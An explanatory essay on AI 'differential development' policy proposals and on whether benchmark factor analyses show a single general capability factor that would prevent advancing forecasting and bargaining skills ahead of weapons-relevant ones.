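# General capability factors and the limits of sequencing AI by domain

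## The proposal to develop some AI capabilities before others

In AI policy, sequencing means deliberately developing some AI capabilities before others. A system that forecasts political events well could warn governments of a coming crisis, while a system that breaks into computer networks or explains how to grow a pathogen could help someone cause one. Supporters want forecasting systems to arrive well before the dangerous ones, so that societies have time to see the danger coming and agree on a response.

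Two groups of abilities matter most to this proposal. Coordination skills, mainly forecasting and bargaining, help people foresee problems and reach or check agreements. Weapons-relevant skills, mainly offensive cyber skills and knowledge of biology and chemistry, could help someone cause mass harm. But AI models that do well at one thing tend to do well at most others, and new models tend to improve in many areas at once. If forecasting and weapons skills can only improve together, no one can choose which to develop first.

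### Differential technological development

Sequencing applies an older idea about technology to AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this idea, which he calls differential technological development, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The idea is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous.

The proposal appeals partly because bans have a mixed record. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg reviews many attempts to suppress technologies, from margarine to nuclear weapons. He finds that bans can work where a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, where few people want it, or where a single authority decides. They tend to fail where people have strong reasons to want the technology and can develop it cheaply and out of sight. None of the bans he reviews was completely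 effective. If somebody will probably build a dangerous technology eventually, it matters a great deal what else exists by then. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and the opposite order would have prevented the massive pandemics that followed Europeans to the New World. In a current example, engineers are racing to deploy encryption that can withstand quantum computers before anyone has one that can break today's codes.

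Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a principle for research funders and regulators. They recommend considering a whole portfolio of technologies and asking whether changing their relative timing would reduce a particular risk. The technologies worth advancing may be defensive (a seat belt protects the passenger without changing the car), may make the risky technology safer (carbon capture on a power plant), or may substitute for it (solar power). Their online forum post announcing the paper, *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, mentions that they nearly called the approach "responsible innovation sequencing".

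The approach works only if people can anticipate what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. Solar power is a fair example of the second. It received years of deliberate support while it was still uncompetitive, and the price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of cumulative shipments.

But Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, expects the approach to work less well for general-purpose technologies such as AI, because their effects are hard to predict and usually mix good with bad. Unlike a seat belt, a forecasting model might well be adapted for a very different purpose.

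### MacAskill's version for AI

The philosopher William MacAskill applied the idea to AI capabilities in *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a short note dated 26 January 2026 from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. He was responding to proposals for an international project that would take over all frontier AI development, usually defined as any training that uses more than a set amount of computing power. He objected that such a project would block the most helpful capabilities along with the most dangerous ones.

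He would restrict less, giving the international project a monopoly only on training that is both above the computing threshold and aimed at particular abilities: automating AI research or chip design, or producing potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. He worries most about automated AI research, because he expects progress to become extremely fast once AI can do all of that work. Companies could still train other large models under close oversight, such as regular capability audits. He thinks this is enforceable because only a handful of companies can afford training at that scale. He also thinks the law doesn't need a perfect definition of the forbidden abilities, since financial fraud law works without a perfect definition of fraud.

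The other half of the plan is to encourage certain capabilities, which MacAskill suggests calling "artificial wisdom". They include AI for forecasting, for policy analysis, for ethical deliberation, for finding trades and treaties that leave every party better off, and for quickly educating decision-makers. Ideally, the world would get narrow superintelligence in these fields before more general or more dangerous systems exist. A narrow superintelligence is far better than any human at one kind of task, as today's chess and Go programs are. Governments could pay for this with grants and prizes, build the systems themselves, or use advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that does not exist yet if someone makes it to specification. MacAskill also points out that a country can gain when its rival has some of these tools, since software that finds mutually beneficial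 treaties, for example, is more useful if both sides have it.

MacAskill names two difficulties with the proposal. The restrictions have to cover every sufficiently dangerous capability, and outsiders must not be able to easily turn a permitted model into a prohibited one with further training. He grants that these problems may be too hard to solve, but still thinks it could be worth accepting slightly more risk from dangerous capabilities in exchange for more of the helpful ones. The proposal is fairly tentative. He describes the note as work in progress, from a line of research he does not plan to pursue, and he does not estimate how large a head start the helpful capabilities could get.

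Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that the head start need not be large. When AI is improving quickly, a few months can separate quite different levels of ability, so "small boosts could flip the ordering of key capabilities". Forethought expects markets to build the most obviously profitable applications soon after they become possible, so a push might speed these up by only weeks or a few months. It might speed up applications with weaker commercial incentives by many months or even years. Forethought also prefers speeding technologies up to slowing them down, because one determined group can build a negotiation tool on its own, while delaying a technology usually takes agreement among many.

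The accompanying *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) concede that market forces or general improvements in AI might overwhelm the effort, much as deep learning made earlier translation software obsolete. The order in which capabilities arrive could also change without anyone choosing it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises the possibility that automated AI research will speed up some kinds of progress more than others, and so affect whether offensive capabilities come before the defences against them.

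### How AI models get their skills, and how researchers measure them

The case against sequencing depends on how developers make AI models. Most of the models at issue are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in response to prompts.

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large and varied collection. Along the way it picks up subjects such as grammar, history and chemistry, with no set curriculum. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on chosen examples, such as well-written legal letters. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

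All three methods change the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A scaffold is software around the model that provides tools, web search, several attempts at a question or a fixed procedure to follow, and it leaves the weights unchanged. It helps the model as a spreadsheet and a checklist help an accountant, who does better work with them without becoming cleverer.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It runs from 1 (both rise in perfect step) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to −1 (one falls in perfect step as the other rises). For example, height and shoe size have a high positive correlation because taller people usually have bigger feet.

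### The objection from general progress

AI models' scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly enough that a single statistical factor accounts for much of the difference between models. Critics of sequencing take this to mean that progress is mostly general. They argue that a government that funds a model better at forecasting will get one that is better all round, including at giving advice on weapons, and will bring forward the date when AI becomes dangerous.

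A post on the forum LessWrong, *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, makes a version of this argument against a related plan to speed up the skills AI systems would need for safety research, such as philosophical reasoning. The post argues that these skills and the risky ones share the same bottlenecks. Current models judge evidence poorly, struggle with messy conceptual problems and are unreliable where there is no answer key, and fixing any of these weaknesses would also speed up AI research in general. Targeting a narrower skill may not help, because training can spill over. The post cites models that trained on logic problems and then improved on unrelated mathematics benchmarks. Even if a technique improved only one skill, somebody else might be able to use it on a different one.

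Some of this applies to coordination skills better than the rest. Forecasting seems less exposed than philosophy because forecasts can eventually be checked against events, such as an election result or the collapse of a ceasefire. A developer could train on forecasting directly, without first solving the general problem of reasoning where no answer exists. Forethought is also less worried about spillover, at least for negotiation tools, which it considers peripheral to core AI progress. Neither side's argument settles the matter. The LessWrong author more or less acknowledges this, offering to update on successful examples of accelerating a narrow skill in language models with no general mechanism behind the gain.

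### Three claims that often run together

"General progress lifts everything" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

A general capability factor can mean that scores correlate across models. The evidence for this is a large table of models and benchmarks, together with tests of whether forecasting, bargaining, cyber and biology scores follow the same pattern as the rest. This evidence does not show why the scores correlate. One underlying ability might lift every skill, or developers might pay to improve many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in either case, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* points out. The second case is like finding that the schools with the best violinists also have the best rowers, because rich schools pay for both coaches. Violin practice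 does nothing for rowing, and a school that sacked its rowing coach would keep its violinists.

It can also mean that training one skill raises others, which is usually called transfer. Testing this causal claim requires training a model on one skill, holding everything else fixed, and measuring the other skills before and after. Transfer can be partial or lopsided. Practice at forecasting might well improve a model's general reasoning without teaching it laboratory techniques that appear nowhere in the forecasting data. The useful measurement is therefore how much of the gain reaches the skills people are worried about.

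Sequencing would fail if nobody could change the order in which skills reach a useful or a dangerous level. Correlation and transfer between skills make this more plausible, but they do not establish it. Two AI skills could improve in perfect step and still cross their thresholds years apart, because one threshold is lower. Similarly, a growing child can reach the light switch years before the top shelf, and a stool lets the child reach the shelf earlier. Whether a modest push could reverse the order of two skills depends on how far apart their dates would otherwise be and how fast the skills are improving.

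Evidence about timing has to cover adoption as well as the models themselves. A forecasting system becomes useful when ministries trust it enough to act on it, which may be long after it first beats human experts on a benchmark. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that human institutions may not speed up along with AI. It also gives the example of software that finds security flaws, which helps both defenders and attackers. In that case, what matters is whether defenders can use the software before harmful uses spread, not the order in which capabilities arrive.

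Even if forecasting and weapons skills turned out to be quite independent, sequencing could still fail. Companies might develop both at once for commercial reasons, or outsiders might fine-tune a permitted model in the way MacAskill fears.

### Four ways of steering

Somebody who wants to change the order has four main technical options.

Targeted training means fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on the favoured skill. It is the most direct method and the most vulnerable to transfer, because it works only if the favoured skill improves clearly more than the dangerous ones.

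Developers can also withhold data by removing material on a chosen subject, such as work on dangerous pathogens, before pretraining begins. The model should then lack knowledge of that subject but remain about as good at everything else. How long this gap lasts matters as much as how large it is, since an outsider with the missing documents might be able to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the model on them or just including them in a prompt.

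A narrow system is one that developers build and train for a single task or a small family of tasks. This definition comes closest to what MacAskill has in mind when he mentions chess and Go. A system that can only play Go is no help to a weapons maker, but Go may be a poor comparison for forecasting a war or brokering a treaty. Go has fixed rules and a board that contains everything relevant to the game, while those tasks seem to call for broad knowledge of the world, and a system with that knowledge may no longer be narrow.

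Scaffolds don't change what the model has learned, so they avoid the problem of transfer through training. A developer might give an existing model a news search and average several of its independent forecasts, reaching a level of forecasting performance that would otherwise require a later model. But attackers can build scaffolds too, and general tools such as web search are useful for many kinds of work. A scaffold's value for sequencing depends on how much more it improves forecasting or bargaining than it improves dangerous skills.

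## Factor analyses of benchmark scores

The evidence that AI abilities rise together comes mostly from factor analysis, a group of statistical methods that psychologists developed for intelligence tests. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one test of mental ability tended to do well on others, and suggested that a single general factor was responsible. Researchers now use the same methods with AI models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests.

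### From a table of scores to a factor

The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how widely their scores spread, so the analyst standardises each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation (a measure of spread), which gives every column a variance of 1. The analyst then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns and arranges the results in a square grid called the correlation matrix.

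Suppose the table has four benchmarks and every pair correlates at 0.7. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the four columns that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights would always raise the variance. The four benchmarks are interchangeable here, so equal weights give the largest variance. The variance of this sum, known as the component's eigenvalue, is 1 + 3 × 0.7 = 3.1, where the 1 is each benchmark's own variance and the 0.7s are its correlations with the other three. The total variance in the table is 4, so the first component explains 3.1 ÷ 4, or 77.5%, of it. Three further components, uncorrelated with the first and with each other, explain 7.5% each.

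That 77.5% is less impressive than it sounds, because the first component would explain 25% of the variance even if the four benchmarks were uncorrelated. This baseline shrinks as benchmarks are added, and the share explained approaches the correlation between them. With forty benchmarks that all correlate at 0.7, the first component explains 71%.

Factor analysis in the strict sense treats each score as a mixture of shared factors and something specific to that benchmark, including noise, and tries to explain only the correlations between benchmarks. A benchmark's loading on a factor measures how strongly the two are correlated, and multiplying the loadings of two benchmarks gives the correlation that the factor implies between them. In the example, a single factor with loadings of about 0.84 fits perfectly, because 0.84 × 0.84 is roughly 0.7. Squaring a loading gives the share of that benchmark's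 variance that the factor explains, which is 70% here. The same table gives 77.5% for the component and 70% for the factor, because the component also absorbs some of the variation specific to each benchmark.

The analyst still has to decide how many factors to keep. Even a table of random numbers contains some chance correlations, which make some components larger than others. In a parallel analysis, the analyst generates many random tables of the same size as the real one and keeps only the components that are larger than their random counterparts. For 50 models and four benchmarks, the largest random eigenvalue would typically be about 1.4. The first component's eigenvalue of 3.1 is well above that, while the other components are smaller than their random counterparts, so the analyst keeps one factor.

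An analyst who keeps more than one factor must also choose whether to rotate them. Suppose two of the four benchmarks test maths and two test writing, with correlations of 0.7 within each pair and 0.2 between the pairs. The first component weights all four benchmarks positively and explains 52.5% of the variance. The second weights maths positively and writing negatively, and explains 32.5%. In this solution, models differ mainly in general ability and then in whether they lean towards maths or writing. Rotation replaces these two dimensions with two others that carry the same information. After the usual rotation, one dimension is almost pure maths and the other almost pure writing, and each explains 42.5% of the variance. The rotated solution no longer has a general factor, although it describes the same scores and still explains 85% of the variance in total.

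### How many factors researchers have found

In the earliest study of this kind on language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues found three factors. They analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a collection of benchmarks. The models dated from 2020 to early 2023 and were mostly GPT-3 and its contemporaries. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They chose the number of factors using a method that balances fit against simplicity, and interpreted the factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Comprehension explained the most variance, 33%, and the three together explained 82%.

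The fit was poor, as the researchers expected with only 29 models. They repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples and found largely the same three factors. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43, so the factors were not independent.

Burnell and colleagues also noticed that models with instruction tuning (fine-tuning to follow requests) tended to score higher on reasoning but lower on language modelling. The comparison is between different models, so it is only weak evidence that one kind of training can improve one ability while weakening another.

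In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample and found less separation between abilities. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models, and cut the sample to 591 because many were near-copies of one another. They selected 12 tests and expected to find four groups of abilities (reasoning, maths, reading and specialist knowledge) beneath one general ability, as in a leading theory of human intelligence. All the tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, but the results did not support the four groups. The three knowledge tests, covering subjects as different as ethics and health, correlated at 0.98 or more.

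Parallel analysis supported a single factor, but a model with only that factor did not fit the data well enough. The final model had a general factor plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading, with allowances for three pairs of very similar tests. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance (the sum of squared loadings, 7.87, divided by the 12 tests). In human test batteries, the general factor usually explains 40 to 50%.

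Some of the gap between models and people may come from the tests. Many had hundreds or thousands of questions, which reduces random error, and models do not get tired or bored. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation dropped to 0.63. They also point out that their tests covered a narrower range of abilities than a good human battery, with nothing on spatial reasoning, for example.

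Both studies are now dated. In the 2024 sample, half of the models with a known size had about 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) or fewer, and the average score on a set of grade-school maths problems was 18%. But the general factor also appears in later data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses models from the same Hugging Face leaderboard, and its plain factor analysis again fits a single factor, as *One Capability or Many?* (2026) notes.

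The clearest recent result covers much more capable models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) collected the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks that developers commonly use to advertise new models, including tests of graduate-level science, competition maths, programming, long documents and the use of software tools. Parallel analysis retained only one factor, which explained 75% of the variance.

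Every benchmark in that study loaded heavily on the factor. Loadings ranged from 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.943 for GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, had a loading of 0.926, which implies a correlation of 0.87 between its scores and those on GPQA Diamond. These results are about the strongest statistical evidence against sequencing AI by domain.

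Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, nevertheless found eight factors. They ran 60 models on 44 tasks, many of them older and easier language-processing tasks, such as recognising a paraphrase or judging whether a film review is favourable. The factors include general language understanding, reading long documents, specialist knowledge, and precision with numbers and summaries. They say that most of these skills depended more on what a developer had trained the model on than on its size. That would be encouraging for sequencing, but it is an interpretation of models that had already been trained. The open models also ranged only from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters.

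The names of the eight factors may also be misleading. MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, loads most heavily on a factor named after entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) and bias. The top scorers on the factor for graduate-level reasoning include Pythia-Chat-7B, a small open chat model that few people would choose for such work.

| Study | Models | Tests | How they chose the number of factors | Factors | Explained variance |
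|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Balance of fit and simplicity | 3 | 82% together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then fit | 1 general, 1 smaller | 65.6% for the general factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eigenvalues above 1 and an 85% target | 8 | About 85% together |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 | 75% |

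### Why the counts differ

Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the data. Burnell and colleagues report three factors and no general one, but the average correlation of 0.56 among their 27 tasks implies that a first principal component would explain at least 58% of the variance (1 + 26 × 0.56, divided by 27, as in the four-benchmark example). Their rotation allowed factors to correlate, so what the tasks have in common appears partly as correlations between the factors.

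Maimon and colleagues used a rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated, so any general ability has to be spread across the eight skills, as it was across maths and writing in the example. Their result is therefore compatible with a large general factor and does not show that the underlying abilities vary independently. Eight skills may well still be preferable to one score for comparing models in detail.

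The number of factors also depends on the rule for choosing it. Maimon and colleagues kept factors with eigenvalues above 1, up to a target of 85% of the variance. This rule is lenient when there are few models and many tasks. With 60 models and 44 tasks, random scores would typically produce a largest eigenvalue of about 3, so some of the factors they kept could easily be noise. All eight factors reappeared when they removed 30% of the models at random, which is somewhat reassuring, although the reduced samples still shared most of their models with the full one.

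The choice of tests probably matters most. Alongside their factor analysis, Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a set of puzzles adapted from tests of human cognition. The overall puzzle score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but scores on one type of puzzle, which involves completing a pattern of shapes in an image, correlated with that average at only 0.09. Ten models is a tiny sample, but adding many puzzles of this type to the main analysis might have produced a second factor.

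Tests of behaviour show yet another factor structure. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found three main factors: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Developers partly choose how readily a model refuses, so there is less reason to expect refusal to rise with the model's other scores.

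A general capability factor is general only across the tests in the table. None of the main capability studies included a dedicated test of forecasting world events or of bargaining.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, turns the general pattern into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Nobody runs every model on every benchmark. Developers stop using old benchmarks once the best models score close to 100%, and they don't go back to test old models on new ones. A simple average of each model's scores would therefore compare models tested on different benchmarks.

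The solution is to use models that took more than one benchmark as links. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which resembles the way exam boards compare candidates who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability and each benchmark gets a difficulty, both on the same scale. In a simple version, a model's expected score depends only on the gap between the two, through an S-shaped curve:

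expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. One unit above, it scores about 73%, and one unit below, about 27%.

If a model from 2024 scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one, the hard benchmark must be two units more difficult. If an older model scores 27% on the easy benchmark and a newer model scores 73% on the hard one, the newer model is four units more capable, even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark. A computer estimates the capabilities of all the models and the difficulties of all the benchmarks at once, finding the values that best match the known scores. The ECI currently draws on 41 benchmarks. The method uses no information about release dates or computing power, yet the estimated capabilities rise in roughly a straight line over time.

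The ECI is built on the assumption that AI ability has one dimension, so it cannot prove that this is true. It would produce a number for every model even if the assumption were badly wrong. The useful evidence is how well the number predicts individual benchmark scores, and Epoch AI finds that it predicts them very well. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for software engineering and maths, for people who want more detail than the overall score provides.

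### Correlations between and within subjects

Epoch AI's correlations between benchmarks suggest that a benchmark's subject makes surprisingly little difference to how it ranks models. For each pair of benchmarks, Epoch AI compared the rankings of the models they had in common, ignoring the exact scores. The median correlation is 0.73 overall, 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category (maths, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for two in different categories. Epoch AI swaps the last two figures in one paragraph of its write-up, but its conclusion that correlations across categories are nearly as high as those within them only makes sense in the order given here. It also gives the number of benchmarks inconsistently, as both 15 and 17.

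The difference between the correlations within categories (0.79) and between them (0.68) is small, so separate subject abilities can explain little of the variation in scores. If four benchmarks, two from each of two categories, had exactly these correlations, the first component would explain 79% of the variance and the contrast between the categories only 11%.

The individual correlations are unreliable, however. Epoch AI required only five shared models per pair of benchmarks, and one unusual model among five can change the ranking a great deal. The correlations also depend on which models are compared, since models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. The "other" category is also of little use to readers interested specifically in forecasting or knowledge of pathogens.

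### The second component

In a separate principal component analysis of the data behind the ECI, Epoch AI found that the first component explained about half of the variance, compared with the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found with ten standard benchmarks. The difference may be partly because Epoch AI's collection is more varied, including video games, computer-aided design and questions about videos as well as the usual science and maths. Still, the first component's weights on the main benchmarks were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it is recognisably a general capability factor.

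The next component explained only slightly more variance than its counterpart in random data in a parallel analysis, and the rest looked like noise. This next component has large positive weights on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own. The tasks include doing office work in a simulated company (0.42), operating a computer (0.37 and 0.35 on two benchmarks) and running a factory in a video game (0.33). It has negative weights on two tests of vision and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics. The researcher who ran the analysis interpreted the component as being good at agentic tasks, bad at vision and perhaps bad at maths, and a colleague said this described Claude.

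The five models that score highest on this component are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest are all OpenAI models. The component is uncorrelated with general capability, so it describes a model's relative strengths rather than its overall level, and a model with a high score is not necessarily bad at maths. A strong Claude model could beat a weaker OpenAI model at both maths and office work, and still be better at office work than its maths results would suggest.

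Epoch AI connects the pattern to Anthropic's priorities. The company had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models were not exceptional at advanced maths without similar investment there. This is some evidence that a developer can shape what its models are good at, even while they improve in general. The evidence is limited, though. The ten models at the two extremes date from 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI estimated the table's many missing scores from the closest matches in the data, which could exaggerate a resemblance between models from the same company.

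The direction of the difference is not especially comforting either, because a model that is unusually good at operating computers over many steps is useful both for office work and for breaking into networks.

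## What a dominant factor can and cannot show

Benchmark scores could correlate because one ability raises them all, or because developers pay to improve many abilities at once. Epoch AI calls these the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In a deep world, developers can raise only that one ability. In a contingent world, each skill takes separate work to improve, so forecasting and weapons-relevant skills rise together only as long as someone pays for both.

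### Two worlds with the same scores

Suppose three developers have budgets of 1, 2 and 3. In the deep world, each budget buys that amount of general ability, so the models rank in order of budget on every benchmark. In the contingent world, each developer divides its budget evenly among forty separate skills, and the models rank in the same order. The benchmark results would differ between the two worlds only if a developer divided its budget unevenly among the skills.

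AlphaGo beat the best human Go players but could do nothing else, which fits the contingent world. A few years later, models trained only to predict ordinary web text began to beat specialised programs at one language task after another, which looks more like the deep world.

Developers now spend heavily on specialised training data, including practice tasks for particular industries. Epoch AI counts this as stronger evidence for the contingent world than the small second component in its scores. If general training already taught models accounting, a company would have little reason to buy practice accounting tasks. But the spending alone doesn't rule out the possibility that such practice also improves many other skills.

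Psychologists were having a similar argument in 1916, when Godfrey Thomson replied to Spearman that test scores could correlate without any general ability if each test drew on many small abilities and the tests shared some of them.

Suppose there are 100 small abilities, all unrelated and equally important, and each test uses 70 of them, chosen at random. Two tests will share 49 on average, so their scores will correlate at about 49 ÷ 70, or 0.7. Four such tests would produce the same correlations, and the same large first component, as the four benchmarks in the earlier example, even though nothing in this setup corresponds to general ability.

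*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies this old dispute to language models. It separates the statistical factor, which Thomson could accept, from the claim that a single capacity causes it, which he denied. For AI, the shared ingredients might be reading comprehension, arithmetic and a stock of facts. Improving any of these would help with both forecasting and biology, while learning how often ceasefires collapse would help mainly with forecasting. If Thomson is right, sequencing is therefore partly possible, and how well it works depends on how much of the favoured skill comes from ingredients that the other skills don't share. In the example, each test uses about 21 abilities that the other doesn't.

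### Release dates

Scores can also correlate just because AI is improving. Suppose two skills have no causal connection, but each rises by one unit a year because developers work on both. Each model also deviates from the trend at random, separately for each skill, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the models' release dates have a standard deviation of s years, the correlation between the skills is:

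correlation = s² ÷ (s² + 0.5²)

The s² term is the variance both skills get from the models' dates, and 0.5² is the variance each skill has on its own. For models spread evenly over about seven years, s is 2 and the correlation is 4 ÷ 4.25, or 0.94. For models spread over about six months, s is 0.15 and the correlation is 0.08, even though the skills are equally unrelated in both cases.

A low correlation among models of the same age can also mislead. If the models have about the same general ability, most of the differences between their scores will be noise, and a real common cause will be hard to detect.

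One remedy is to fit a line through each benchmark's scores over time, then correlate how far each model scores above or below that line. In the example above, almost no correlation would remain. Krakauer did this for 19 models on five benchmarks of general knowledge, science, maths and programming. The first component still explained 77% of the variance, compared with 90% before the trend was removed, and every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively.

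So release date explains only a modest part of the pattern in those data. However, subtracting a straight line removes only steady progress, so a burst of improvement across all five benchmarks would remain. Models of the same age also differ in their developers' budgets. Llama 2 70B Chat, an open model from July 2023, has the lowest overall score in the set, which is 0 on Krakauer's scale, where the best model gets 100. GPT-4 came out four months earlier and scores 58. OpenAI probably spent far more on it, and a bigger budget could produce that gap in either of Epoch AI's worlds.

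### Model size

In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns looked for the influence of model size. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that earlier models found difficult. The tasks include detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them.

Kearns's ordinary factor analysis had five factors, but the largest explained 72% of the variance shared by the tasks. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor, and parameter count accounted for 47% of the variation in those scores, even though the factor analysis used only the task scores. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for model size.

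Model size seems to explain only part of the correlation between tasks. When Kearns subtracted the score expected for each model's size, the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first component's share of the variance fell from about 62% to 49%. The rest could come from the amount or quality of training data, since two models of the same size may have been trained very differently.

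Size and general ability can also be parts of the same explanation. Larger models might do better at most tasks because size improves one underlying ability, just as practice might make a runner faster over every distance by improving the heart. If so, correcting for size removes part of the general ability the analyst is looking for.

Kearns's main contribution is a "structured capabilities model", which separates scale from capabilities. Size influences several capabilities, each of which also varies for other reasons. The capabilities then determine the scores through an S-shaped curve that allows for lucky guesses. This approach produces three substantial factors instead of one dominant one, and they explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first covers simple counting and parsing, and even fairly small models do well on it. The second covers sarcasm and some logical reasoning,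 and performance on it improves at larger sizes. The third covers tasks with many steps to keep track of, and only the largest models do well on it.

The split seems to come mostly from the S-shaped curve, although Kearns presents it as a result of accounting for size. A version of the model with the curve but no information about size produced almost the same factors, explaining 41%, 37% and 14%. The model also allows its factors to correlate, and all three still rise with size, so the split is not evidence that anyone could improve one without the others. Kearns acknowledges that the analysis is observational and cannot establish causes.

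All three groups of tasks improve with scale, but models become able to handle them at different sizes, so the capabilities arrive in a definite order. This gives some support to sequencing. Unfortunately, the order seems to follow the difficulty of the tasks, which policymakers did not choose.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer's title refers to a fall in the general factor over time. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 80% among models from April to September 2024. It explained 64% among later models, including the first "reasoning" models (trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Krakauer thinks AI abilities are becoming more diverse.

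The evidence for this is weak, and Krakauer calls the results provisional. The 64% comes from four models, and random scores for four models on four benchmarks would typically give a first component of about 60%. The 92% comes from eight models and the 80% from seven. The period behind the 80% is also only half as long, which tends to reduce correlations for the reason given above. Some of the benchmarks were also becoming too easy to separate the best models. When Krakauer instead added models one at a time to a growing set, the first component's share hardly changed, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%.

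He also subtracted the first component from the five-benchmark data. The leftover correlations averaged −0.24, but the subtraction would produce an average of about −0.25 even if only noise remained. This is because a model that is above its own general level on some benchmarks has to be below it on others. The negative average is therefore not evidence that models trade one ability for another.

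Among the individual pairs, competition maths correlates with graduate-level science (0.59) and grade-school maths with short programming exercises (0.53), while grade-school maths and graduate-level science have a strong negative correlation (−0.80). Krakauer interprets this as a division between reasoning and execution. It could just as well be a division between hard and easy tests, since the two maths benchmarks fall on opposite sides. Scores on an easy test level off while scores on a hard one are still rising, which can make one ability look like two.

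### Four abilities instead of one

A September 2026 version of the ECI scores each model on four abilities. The weights on these abilities vary by benchmark, much as a physics exam might depend heavily on maths and slightly on reading, and strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. One ability covers abstract puzzles, another scientific knowledge and reasoning, and a third long agentic tasks. The fourth is based mainly on old question-answering benchmarks that nobody has run on the newest models.

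The four abilities predict left-out scores considerably better than a single ability does, but the test-takers in this version include people as well as models. People tend to find the abstract puzzles easy and graduate science very hard, while many models show the opposite pattern. Some of the improvement may therefore come from differences between people and machines, which are irrelevant to whether AI abilities can develop separately.

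The data are also extremely sparse, with only 6% of the possible scores available, or about six for the average test-taker. Repeated runs of the same calculation produced two different sets of abilities until the modellers added the assumptions that human experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything and that each release in a model family probably improves on the last. Even with these assumptions, the runs disagreed when the calculation used three abilities instead of four. The assumption about model families is reasonable, but it may itself produce some of the tendency for abilities to rise together.

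WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions that test knowledge useful for making weapons. The most relevant detail for sequencing is that its chemistry and biology questions fall under the same ability as graduate science and advanced maths. None of the four abilities corresponds to forecasting or bargaining.

### Training every model before testing it

Two models can also score differently on a benchmark because one has had more practice with that kind of question. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this "training on the test task". The model never sees the actual questions, so this isn't cheating. A developer who knows that customers look at scores on multiple-choice exams may include many such exams in the training data.

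To correct for differences in how well models are prepared for a test, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same relevant examples before comparing them. On MMLU, newer models had seemed to get more out of a given amount of pretraining computation than older ones. After the extra training, old and new models followed the same relationship between computation and accuracy, which showed that the newer models' apparent advantage had come from better preparation.

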